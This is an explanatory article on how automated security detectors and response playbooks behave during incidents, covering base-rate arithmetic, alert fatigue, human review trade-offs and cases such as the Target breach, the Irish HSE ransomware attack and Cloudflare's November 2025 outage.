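# Keeping automated security detection understandable and interruptible during incidents

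## What automated security systems do during an incident

Automated security systems are programs that monitor computers, networks and user accounts for signs of attack and often act on what they find. They produce more warnings than any one person could read, so a large organisation usually has a security operations centre (SOC), a team that reads the warnings, investigates them and responds. Analysts are the people in a SOC who judge individual warnings. The broader term "operator" covers anyone responsible for running or repairing the system during an incident, including the engineers who keep the service online.

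The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as anything observable that involves a computing asset, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. A cybersecurity incident jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", violates security rules, or is about to do either. Operators need a broader definition because they often don't know whether a failing service is under attack or has a bad configuration file. For them, an incident is any event that threatens a service or its data, whether the cause is an attack, a fault or not yet known.

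### One login, from log record to recovery

Suppose someone uses an accountant's password to log in at 3:12 a.m. from a country where her company has no office. The login service records the time, account, network address and device. A log correlation platform, known as SIEM (security information and event management), copies the record into a central store alongside records from firewalls, laptops and applications. Combining these records is fiddly because one source may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and engineers have to reconcile clocks from different time zones before putting events in order (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, 2025). If a company forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that hold its user accounts, the platform has a blind spot over the other two.

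The record then goes to a detector, which is any rule, statistical model or learned model that marks activity as suspicious. Here the detector might be a rule that combines the odd login with a second record, such as a new instruction to forward the accountant's mail to an outside address. The detector then sends an alert, a report that something may be an attack, to a person or another program. Alerts start much of a SOC's work, but not all of it. The first warning may well come from the accountant, asking why her mail has stopped. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 86% of respondents named alerts from endpoint security as a trigger for a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users.

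The next step is triage, the decision to close an alert, investigate it or escalate it. Nelson and colleagues describe a preliminary review that verifies whether an incident has occurred and estimates its severity and urgency. In practice, most of the effort goes into gathering information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts. To settle a typical alert, an analyst checked outside intelligence services to see whether an address was malicious, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's temporary network address to a device, and matched the device to a person. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and a small fraction of the time deciding whether an alert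 was a real intrusion or a harmless event that had tripped a rule.

If the analyst concludes that someone has stolen the account, she can contain the incident by disabling the account, ending its open sessions or isolating the laptop. Software can also take these steps without waiting for her. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security tools automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network, but they recommend that people also be able to choose and carry out containment by hand. They also suggest that the team consider how long each measure should last, since the team may have to remove an emergency workaround within hours.

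Recovery restores what the incident affected. Somebody first has to remove whatever the intruder left behind, in this case the forwarding instruction. Then the accountant gets a new password and her account back. If there was no intruder and she was just working while on holiday, recovery means undoing the containment.

### The tools and the detectors inside them

Several products share this work. Endpoint protection runs on each laptop or server, monitors files and running programs, and can cut the machine off from the network. A web application firewall sits in front of a website, inspects incoming requests and blocks those that resemble attacks. The SIEM platform correlates records from other sources. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which respond to particular kinds of event with predefined sequences of actions, such as quarantining a system,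 blocking traffic or revoking credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured playbook can treat ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt the service.

The newest addition is AI agents that investigate alerts, which are language models that can call other tools and choose each query based on the previous result. Banstola and colleagues built one for their university SOC. It ran the lookups described above and drafted a report with screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and an analyst then decided what to do with the ticket. All of its tools were read-only, so a bad run could waste an investigation but not change any systems. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases they gave it, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. These results are encouraging, but they come from one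 site and a small group of experienced volunteers, and the time saving relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The researchers concluded that making the output easy to check increased adoption more than accuracy alone did. Palmer (2026) reports in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that some other organisations now let agents block network addresses and update blacklists.

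Inside these products sit different kinds of detector:

- A signature is a fixed pattern taken from a known attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. It is dependable against attacks that somebody has already catalogued and useless against the rest.
- Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline of normal behaviour and marks departures from it, like a login at 3:12 a.m. It needs a lot of data, and plenty of unusual behaviour is innocent.
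- A learned classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless activity. It gives each new event a score, and operators choose the score above which an event becomes an alert.
- Language-model triage usually comes after one of the others has raised an alert. The model takes in the alert and related records as text and writes a verdict with reasons. It can cope with situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but a wrong verdict may read as fluently as a right one.

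### Counting a detector's mistakes

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alert about harmless activity, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alert. The table gives invented counts for a detector that checked 1,000 logins, 20 of them by attackers.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 (true positives) | 35 (false positives) | 50 |
| No alert | 5 (false negatives) | 945 (true negatives) | 950 |
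| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 events, 20 of which are attacks, and raises alerts on 50 events, including 15 of the attacks. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real attacks, which is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The base rate is the share of all examined events that are attacks, which is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Real base rates are often far lower, which lowers precision even when the detector is good.

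Analysts can see precision on every shift, because all 50 alerts land in their queue. Recall is much harder to see, because the five missed attacks produce no ticket. Teams' record-keeping reflects this. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that, of 536 security and IT practitioners surveyed, 45% judged their AI tools by the time and money saved and 37% tracked precision, but only 25% tracked recall. A team that tracks only the hours saved could miss a growing share of attacks and still believe that things were going well.

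### Interpretability and controllability

Even a detector with good performance metrics will sometimes be wrong during an incident, and what happens next depends on its operators. Interpretability is how well an operator can tell what the system did, what evidence it acted on, and what it will do next. Controllability is how well an operator can limit, override, stop and undo the system's actions in the time available.

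During an incident, an operator may understand what an automated security system is doing but be unable to stop it, or be able to stop it without knowing whether she should. Suppose a playbook disables any account that logs in from a blacklisted address, and someone has blacklisted the company's own remote-access gateway by mistake. An operator with excellent logs sees the accounts being disabled and finds the entry responsible within a minute, but she can do little because only the vendor can edit the list. At another company, the operator can turn the playbook off at once, but his screen shows only that the accounts were "high risk", so he can't tell whether the playbook is malfunctioning or holding back a real wave of logins with stolen passwords. If he turns it off during an attack, he gives the attacker access to the accounts, and if he leaves it on during a malfunction, the whole company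 is locked out.

The words "in the time available" matter in the definition because undoing an action can take much longer than taking it. A playbook can disable a thousand accounts in seconds, but if restoring them takes two days of support calls, the operator has some ability to undo the action, but not much.

### Why incidents are the hard case

During an incident, legitimate activity looks unusual. Engineers log in at night with emergency privileges, traffic moves from a failed data centre to a healthy one, and hundreds of people reset their passwords in the same hour. An anomaly detector may well flag all of this. Nelson and colleagues note that anomalies "may have benign or malicious foundations", and an incident produces many of both kinds.

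Analysts also have little time. According to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a thorough investigation of an alert takes about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. Prophet sells AI tools for SOCs, so it benefits if manual work looks slow, but the lookups that Banstola and colleagues describe make the figures plausible. Attackers can move much faster. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Matt Bromiley, who wrote the SANS survey report and also works as an incident responder, recalls an intruder who went from exploring the victim's network to spreading through it within minutes. He suspected that AI had written the attacker's scripts but had no proof. This is a single case, but at that pace a 45-minute investigation would end well after the damage had spread. Bromiley points out that alert thresholds and on-call rotas are based on the assumption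 that attackers linger.

The other difficulty is that attacks and malfunctions can look alike. A flood of connection requests may come from a hostile network of hijacked machines, or from a company's own app retrying in a loop after a faulty update. Employees may be locked out by an intruder or by the company's own automated response playbook. The security tools themselves may be at fault, and Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring them for tampering, failure or compromise. During an attack, an operator generally wants to keep the defences on and perhaps tighten them, but if a defence is causing the problem, she wants to turn it off. She has to choose while she still has little evidence, so she needs to understand the system and be able to stop it at the same moment.

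### Adoption and trust in 2026

Organisations have adopted AI for this work quickly. In Bromiley's survey, 78% of respondents said their organisation was actively using AI in its cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Only 27% called their deployment mature. Every respondent's organisation either used AI or planned to, so the 78% does not describe the industry as a whole. The SANS Institute (2026), the training organisation that ran the survey, names fourteen sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Datadog. Bromiley works at Prophet Security. Many of these companies sell security products, which makes the unflattering results somewhat more credible.

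About 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. They mainly complained about false positives, poor recognition of new threats, and confident output that was wrong. About two-thirds said AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in Bromiley's report, thinks teams are now using AI at a scale that exposes its flaws, not that AI has become worse. That seems likely, although the survey can't establish it.

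Trust also varies by task. When asked where they had confidence in AI decisions made without a human, 49% of respondents chose threat classification, 37% chose incident response, and only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. It is odd that incident response ranked above confirmation, because a sound response depends on confirming the threat. Some respondents may have taken "incident response" to mean routine tasks.

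The separate SANS survey of SOCs also suggests that teams adopt tools before they define procedures for using them. Of Crowley's 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. Horizon3.ai sponsored the survey, and Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* page lists Dataminr as a sponsor too.

Figures for AI agents are lower and less consistent. Palmer cites Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence vendor, which found that 25% of security teams were actively using agents for defence and another 20% were running pilots. One respondent said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs, in which 39% had AI in full production. The two companies asked different questions, so their results don't contradict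 each other. But vendors' figures deserve caution even when the questions look similar. Dropzone found that 55% of alerts are never investigated, while Prophet, which surveyed 250 professionals, put the figure at 28%, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026).

The value of these tools is less clear than their adoption. In the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, based on roughly 200 SOCs, about 10% of respondents said that AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% said some or none (cited in The Hacker News, 2026). *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes more positive responses in a survey by Swimlane, a security automation vendor, of 500 staff at organisations that already use AI. Nearly nine in ten said that AI had made their work more satisfying, and more than nine in ten said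 that they could catch an incorrect or incomplete recommendation. The latter figure reflects respondents' opinion of their own skill, and their biggest worry about expanding AI was that analysts would rely on it too heavily.

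## Why most alerts are false, and what that does to analysts

Most alerts are false because attacks are rare. A company's detectors may examine a million harmless events for every few malicious ones, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless events produces more false alerts than real ones. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives were still the leading operational burden on security teams at the end of 2025.

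### The base-rate calculation

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the arithmetic using Bayes' rule. Tests of a detector measure how likely an alert is when there is an attack. An analyst needs to know the reverse, how likely an attack is when there is an alert, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | harmless) × P(harmless)]

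P(alert | attack) is the detector's recall, and P(attack) is the base rate. P(alert | harmless) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that raise an alert. This rate can be very different from the share of alerts that are false, which is what analysts usually complain about, but the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a company's detectors examine a million events a day, 20 of them malicious. They catch 90% of the malicious events and raise alerts on 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so more than 98% of the alerts are false even though the false-positive rate is only 0.1%.

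Suppose a data centre fails, traffic moves elsewhere and engineers log in at odd hours. The false-positive rate rises tenfold, even though the attackers are doing nothing different. The security team can still read only 500 alerts a day, and the alerts arrive in no useful order.

| | Normal day | Unusual day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless events that raise an alert | 0.1% | 1% |
| True alerts | 18 | 18 |
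| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Real alerts among the 500 the team reads | about 9 | about 1 |

On the unusual day, there is about a 40% chance that the team sees no real alert, even though the analysts are no worse at their jobs and the detectors still catch 90% of the malicious events. The example is a little harsh, since one intrusion often sets off several alerts and the team may need to spot only one.

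Axelsson's example was a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alerts would still be real. The reliability of an alert therefore depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the share of intrusions detected. Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

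Those detectors are long obsolete, but the problem persists. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent measurement in one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That is about one in 10,000, much worse than on the unusual day above.

Axelsson also suspected that the most ambitious detector test of his time, which varied the attacks, had kept the harmless background traffic much the same. If so, the test could not show how many false alerts the detectors would raise when harmless activity took a new form.

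### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21, from seven SOCs in Britain, Bulgaria and India. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", but that his team still had to look at them.

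People used "false positive" for two different things. Some meant a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security had happened. One SOC had a customer that sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks.

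Others meant what one interviewee called a benign trigger, where the rule matches exactly what its author intended but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that runs a lot of old Java and has accepted the risk.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%. They based this on what interviewees said, not on a count of alerts, and they recruited through senior managers they could reach, mainly at security companies. Survey respondents' figures also varied widely. One said 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

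Both kinds count as false in the base-rate calculation because both fill the queue with harmless events, but they need different fixes. Someone can rewrite a clumsy rule, but the Java rule has nothing wrong with it, so the analyst needs to know something about the company instead. That knowledge goes out of date quickly. One analyst described a huge surge in network diagnostic traffic that the networking team, sitting at the next desks, couldn't explain. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC.

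The two meanings of "false positive" may also explain a disagreement among researchers. An earlier study that Alahmadi and colleagues cite found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. Staff who think benign triggers show the tools working properly could well say that, even if they face the same queue of alerts as analysts who call those triggers false positives.

Analysts sometimes add to the volume of alerts themselves. Several interviewees worked for outsourced SOCs, where missing a real attack can bring a fine or make the analyst look incompetent, so they tended to pass doubtful alerts on to the customer.

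### How alert fatigue works

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that occurs when people receive too many alerts and most are false or unimportant. Part of it is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm that has usually been wrong. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, Axelsson thought most people would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

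In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked two groups of participants to judge simulated alerts. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alerts had a median time 40% longer and median precision 47% lower, but the groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

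The lower precision is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. An analyst who recognises 80% of real alerts and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% if half the alerts were false. If 86% were false, her precision would fall to 39% even if she judged every alert as well as before, because she would have more false alerts to get wrong. So the experiment is better evidence that false alerts slow people down than that they make people careless, although no short experiment can reproduce months of night shifts.

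In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people also tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Unlike in the cry-wolf effect, the person does look, but has come to expect nothing and decides too readily that nothing is there. Removing false alerts carelessly could therefore leave an analyst who sees attacks so rarely that they fail to recognise one.

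Analysts also develop ways to cope. Ndichu and colleagues describe them skimming the queue by severity, relying too much on the tool's severity score, and writing blanket suppression rules, which hide every alert that fits a description. These rules save time every day, but they also hide an attacker's activity if it fits the description, and the team then has no ticket showing what it missed.

Many alerts are never investigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey, commissioned by the security vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. If all seven worked every day, each would investigate about 229 alerts, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Practitioners told Prophet that a thorough investigation takes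 45 minutes or more, so "investigated" must often mean a glance or a check by software.

Other surveys give very different volumes. Prophet Security puts the median organisation at about 100 alerts a day, but the largest environments pull the mean close to 1,000. The Ponemon average probably reflects big organisations too. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that even a fully staffed SOC most commonly has only two to ten people. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that giving 4,500 alerts ten minutes each would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. It also cites the 2025 survey's finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts.

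Practitioners complain about more than alert volume. The SANS Institute reported when announcing its 2026 SOC survey that they saw too many unconnected alerts and had too little shared context to act on. Among leaders, 24% named a lack of enterprise-wide visibility as their biggest barrier, more than named staffing.

### Target, 2013

In November 2013, intruders used a refrigeration contractor's stolen login to enter the network of Target, a large American retailer. They put malware on the payment terminals to copy card details, and on 30 November they installed a second kind on a server to carry the data out. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), Target's FireEye malware detection system raised urgent alerts each time the intruders installed a version of the second malware. Target's Symantec antivirus had also detected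 malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

The intruders moved stolen data out of the network for about two weeks, starting on 2 December. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach when the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December. The intruders took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

The FireEye system could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off, which left the decision to people. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a DataBreaches.net post, quotes a Reuters report in which two security experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned it off, because it was known for flagging legitimate data and could halt email and web traffic. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's SOC in Bangalore picked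 up the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

It isn't certain that alert fatigue was the reason. The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought Target's analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system alarmed often. The staff worked from press reports and outside analyses, before Target had finished its own forensic examination. The DataBreaches.net post describes a clearer case at the retailer Neiman Marcus, where intruders set off almost 60,000 alarms and its staff dismissed them as false positives.

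### The Irish health service, 2021

On 18 March 2021, an employee of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) opened a malicious spreadsheet from an email. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, criminals used the access they had gained to encrypt systems across the HSE and six hospitals. The HSE switched off all its computer systems, many healthcare workers went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which lists several missed warnings.

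The earliest detection came on 31 March, when antivirus software on the first infected computer found Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the malicious commands but let them run. The investigators found no significant activity by the intruder from 1 April to 6 May, so the HSE had more than a month to act before the attack resumed.

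On 10 May, one hospital asked its security provider about Cobalt Strike alerts. The provider said the risk was low because the antivirus had dealt with the threat, but PwC found that the antivirus had failed to quarantine the malicious files. On 12 May, another hospital reset 4,500 passwords and asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses. Both addresses belonged to HSE servers, but HSE staff concluded that the hospital was the source of the problem. On 13 May, the HSE's security provider warned by email that at least 16 systems had unhandled threats dating back to 7 May. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

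The HSE had more than 70,000 devices and about 15 full-time equivalent staff in cybersecurity roles, two of them students. It had no monitoring operation that could investigate alerts across its network. Its main problem was that the people who received warnings lacked the skills or the remit to connect them. PwC doesn't describe a team worn down by too many alerts, and fewer false ones would have helped the HSE less than they might have helped Target.

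Ireland's Department of Health received a warning about the same intruder on 13 May. It contacted the national cybersecurity centre and brought in a response company, which equipped most of the department's machines with software that could detect and block the attack. The software stopped the ransomware on the vast majority of the department's systems.

At both Target and the HSE, a tool detected the attack while its automatic response was off, and nobody took the action it would have taken. Blocking might not have ended either attack. The HSE intruder already had a way back into the first computer after a restart, and might have tried other tools.

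### Grouping, ranking, tuning and screening

A team that can't read every alert can combine related alerts, read the most important ones first, make the detectors stricter, or let software discard alerts that look harmless. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI methods for these tasks.

**Grouping** turns many alerts into one case. The DeepCASE system learns which sequences of events tend to occur together and clusters similar sequences, so an analyst can judge a whole cluster at once. In a test that included data from a real enterprise, it cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. That would bring the unusual day's 10,000 alerts back to about the normal number. But DeepCASE saves work by matching new sequences to clusters analysts have already labelled, and an unusual day may well bring sequences nobody has labelled. Most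 of the more elaborate grouping systems have results only on public benchmarks, and some summarise so heavily that they can hide rare attack paths.

**Ranking** changes the order of alerts but not their number. A perfect ranking would put all 18 real alerts at the top on both days, so the team would see every one however many false alerts there were. Rankings in practice are much less reliable. Ndichu and colleagues find that severity alone is a poor guide, and that good ranking must also consider how important each machine is, who uses it and what they normally do. An organisation without an inventory of its machines can't supply this information. Most of the studies measure how well a system classifies alerts overall, so a team can't tell from those results how many real attacks will appear among the 500 alerts it has time to read.

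**Tuning** changes the detector itself, usually by raising the score at which an event becomes an alert. Suppose a stricter threshold halves the detection rate to 45% but cuts false positives tenfold. On the normal day, the company gets nine true alerts and about 100 false ones. The team reads them all, so it sees as many real alerts as before for about a fifth of the reading. On the unusual day, it sees four or five instead of one. But 11 of the 20 malicious events now raise no alert, however many analysts the company hires. Whether tuning works this well on a real detector depends on how well its scores separate attacks from ordinary activity. Tuning also takes labour, and Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of it fell to the analysts.

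**AI screening** uses a model trained on analysts' past decisions to discard alerts before anyone reads them. One system cut false positives in real company logs by 53%. If the filter discarded no real alerts, that would leave about 490 alerts on the normal day, which the team could read in full. On the unusual day it would leave about 4,700, and a team reading 500 of them would see about two of the 18 real alerts. An earlier system from the same line of research kept 99.6% of the most critical alerts and let through almost no false ones, but its developers tested it at only one organisation.

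Ndichu and colleagues helped build some of the systems they review, though they had other co-authors grade the evidence for those systems. Their overall assessment is cautious. Only a small share of the studies tested a system in a working SOC. They also warn that a study can exaggerate performance if it mixes old and new data when training and testing, because a filter in real use can't learn from future data. Attackers can disguise their activity to look like alerts the filter discards, and few production studies test defences against this.

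To recognise benign triggers, a filter also needs information about what is normal for the company. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that the most popular approach to AI in SOCs, at 38%, is to use vendors' tools without customising them. Building AI tools in-house may not solve the problem, since Prophet found that 46% of teams that had done so had scrapped or replaced them. Still, 72% of teams already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter.

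### Can too much human review lower detection?

Having a person check every alert before anything happens reduces false alarms but also lowers detection, according to a mathematical model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026). In the model, three layers of detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts confirm 90% of the real alerts they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. Raising the share of alerts they review from 12% to 100% cuts the false-alarm probability from 0.126 to 0.007, but it also cuts the probability of detecting an attack from 0.971 to 0.885.

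Detection falls as review increases because the model assumes that software acts on every unreviewed alert and that the action always works. A real attack that skips review therefore always counts as caught, while analysts have a 10% chance of dismissing one that they review. Under that assumption, detection is highest with no review at all. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend a balance between full review and none, but that balance has to come from weighing detection against other factors.

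For every 1,000 events, 20 of them attacks, the model with 12% review catches about 19 attacks and acts against about 124 harmless events. With full review, it catches about 18 attacks and acts against seven harmless events. Few companies would accept more than a hundred wrongly blocked accounts or machines to catch one or two more attacks.

Target and the HSE had no automatic response to the threats that people failed to handle. If unreviewed alerts lead to no action, the same equations show the detection probability rising from about 0.11 with 12% review to 0.885 with full review. If an automatic response stops some of the attacks behind unreviewed alerts, more review helps only when that response stops a real attack less often than an analyst recognises one. With the model's figures, the two are equal when the automatic response stops 90% of real attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge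 that an unreliable automatic response would strengthen the case for human review.

They also assume that analysts review a random selection of alerts and never tire, and they have not tested the model on data from a real SOC. The 90% figure for analysts is an illustrative assumption. A SOC that wanted to use the model would have to measure separately how often its analysts dismiss real attacks and how often its automatic responses fail to stop them.

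## How detectors go wrong when conditions are unusual

In the base-rate example, a data centre failed and the false-positive rate rose tenfold, although the attackers had changed nothing. Detectors and the defences attached to them tend to fail in four ways under such conditions. Emergency work can look like an attack, legitimate traffic can fall outside the range the detector learned, the detector's own inputs can break, and an automatic defence can worsen the event that triggered it. Several of these can happen in one incident, while the operators are still working out whether they are under attack.

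### Emergency work resembles an attack

Suppose a company's payment service fails at 2 a.m. An engineer logs in from home with an administrator account she last used eight months ago. She installs a diagnostic tool on forty servers, copies a large database to test a repair, turns off a firewall rule that may be causing the failure, and restarts everything. An intruder with a stolen administrator password might do the same things in the same order.

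Suppose an engineer uses a rarely active account to repair a payment service during an outage. The detector works from log records, which show what she did but not why. If it was trained on ordinary weeks, it has few examples of activity from this account, so it gives hers a high anomaly score. Rules for known attack techniques may match too, because intruders often use the same administrative tools as engineers. If an automated playbook then disables her account, the payment service stays down and she needs another way in. That may be break-glass access, emergency access that bypasses normal approval and leaves a log for later review. People use it so rarely that her second login looks even more suspicious than her first.

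Real repairs can look like sabotage. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many of the world's websites, had a serious outage on 18 November 2025. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, its chief executive, Prince (2025), recounts how engineers routed some services around the company's main traffic-handling software, inserted a file by hand into the queue that supplies every machine on the network, and forced a restart. A saboteur with inside access could well take the same steps, though Prince doesn't report that any detector raised an alert about them.

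A SOC could relax its detectors for the responders' accounts once somebody declares an incident. That would cut false alerts, but it would also help hide an intruder who had taken over one of those accounts, or who had caused the incident to get the exemption. Exempting only particular accounts on particular machines for a few hours is safer, but somebody has to set this up during the emergency.

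### Legitimate traffic leaves the learned range

A simple anomaly detector for traffic measures how far the current volume is from the average, relative to how much the volume normally varies:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

A detector can score traffic as z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the current volume, μ is the average the detector has learned, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation. Suppose a website normally receives 10,000 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the detector raises an alert when z exceeds 4, which means above 14,000 requests. A data centre elsewhere fails, and its 8,000 requests a minute move to this site. The volume is now 18,000 and z is 8, although every request comes from a real customer. If the alert triggers blocking, the site may turn away the customers who were redirected to it.

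Many detectors keep updating their baseline, which can leave the threshold too high after an incident. If this one updates its average to 18,000 and the standard deviation stays the same, its threshold rises to 22,000. When the failed data centre recovers and traffic drops back to 10,000, an attacker can add almost 12,000 requests a minute without raising an alert, compared with 4,000 before the incident.

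A learned classifier scores even events that resemble nothing in its training examples, and an operator may not be able to recognize these events from the score alone.

Some defences check traffic less carefully when it is further from normal. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, defends its customers against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. IT Pro's 2021 article *Microsoft mitigated 'largest ever' 2.4Tbps DDoS attack* quotes an Azure manager who explained that when traffic is extremely far from its baseline, the system skips its normal detection steps and starts blocking immediately. This is sensible because a flood of that size could overwhelm a service while slower checks were still running. But if legitimate traffic ever jumps that far, the system also skips the checks that could stop it from being blocked by mistake.

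Detectors that use a fixed limit instead of a learned range can also mistake legitimate traffic for an attack. Cato Networks' *Understanding the Azure Protection Mechanism Related to Azure Sites* describes such a limit on traffic leaving Azure. Cato sells a networking service that carries companies' traffic through encrypted tunnels. If more than 200,000 packets a second go to one destination address, Azure treats the traffic as a possible outbound attack and cuts it to 1,000 packets a second. A legitimate tunnel that grows from 190,000 packets a second to 210,000 would therefore lose more than 99% of its packets. Azure adds together the traffic from all its sources to that address, so no single sender has to exceed the limit. The customer sees severe packet loss, which looks more like a broken network than a security decision.

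### Cloudflare's detector received a bad file

Cloudflare's outage began with the data that one of its detectors relied on. Its Bot Management product uses a learned model to score how likely it is that each request to a customer's website came from a program. Customers write rules that block requests with bot-like scores. The model uses about 60 features, or traits of a request. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new file of these features, which Cloudflare sent to every machine on its network so the model could keep up with new bots.

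At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database. Users already had implicit access to underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit so that the company could control queries more finely. The query that produced the feature file selected columns by table name without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying tables, so the file contained duplicate features.

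The software on each machine reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, and the bad file had more. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, which is within the limit. Elsewhere he writes that the number of rows "more than" doubled.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one. The new version had no code to handle the error caused by an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors to the affected websites got error pages. The old version kept running but could not calculate scores correctly, so it gave all traffic a bot score of zero. A rule that blocks scores below 30, for example, blocks a zero even when the zero results from a fault. Customers with such rules turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors, while customers who didn't use bot scores in their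 rules noticed nothing.

The old proxy did less damage overall, and engineers later moved two internal services back to it for that reason. But its failure was harder to recognise than an error page, because a zero looks like a normal result from a working detector. A website owner could easily have concluded that bots were attacking. She might also have been unable to turn her rule off, because most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't get in between 11:30 and 13:10. The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was also down.

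Broken inputs can also cause missed attacks. During the same outage, Cloudflare's email security product lost access to a source of reputation data on network addresses. This made its spam detection less accurate and kept some of its checks for newly created domains from triggering. Prince reports no critical effect on customers.

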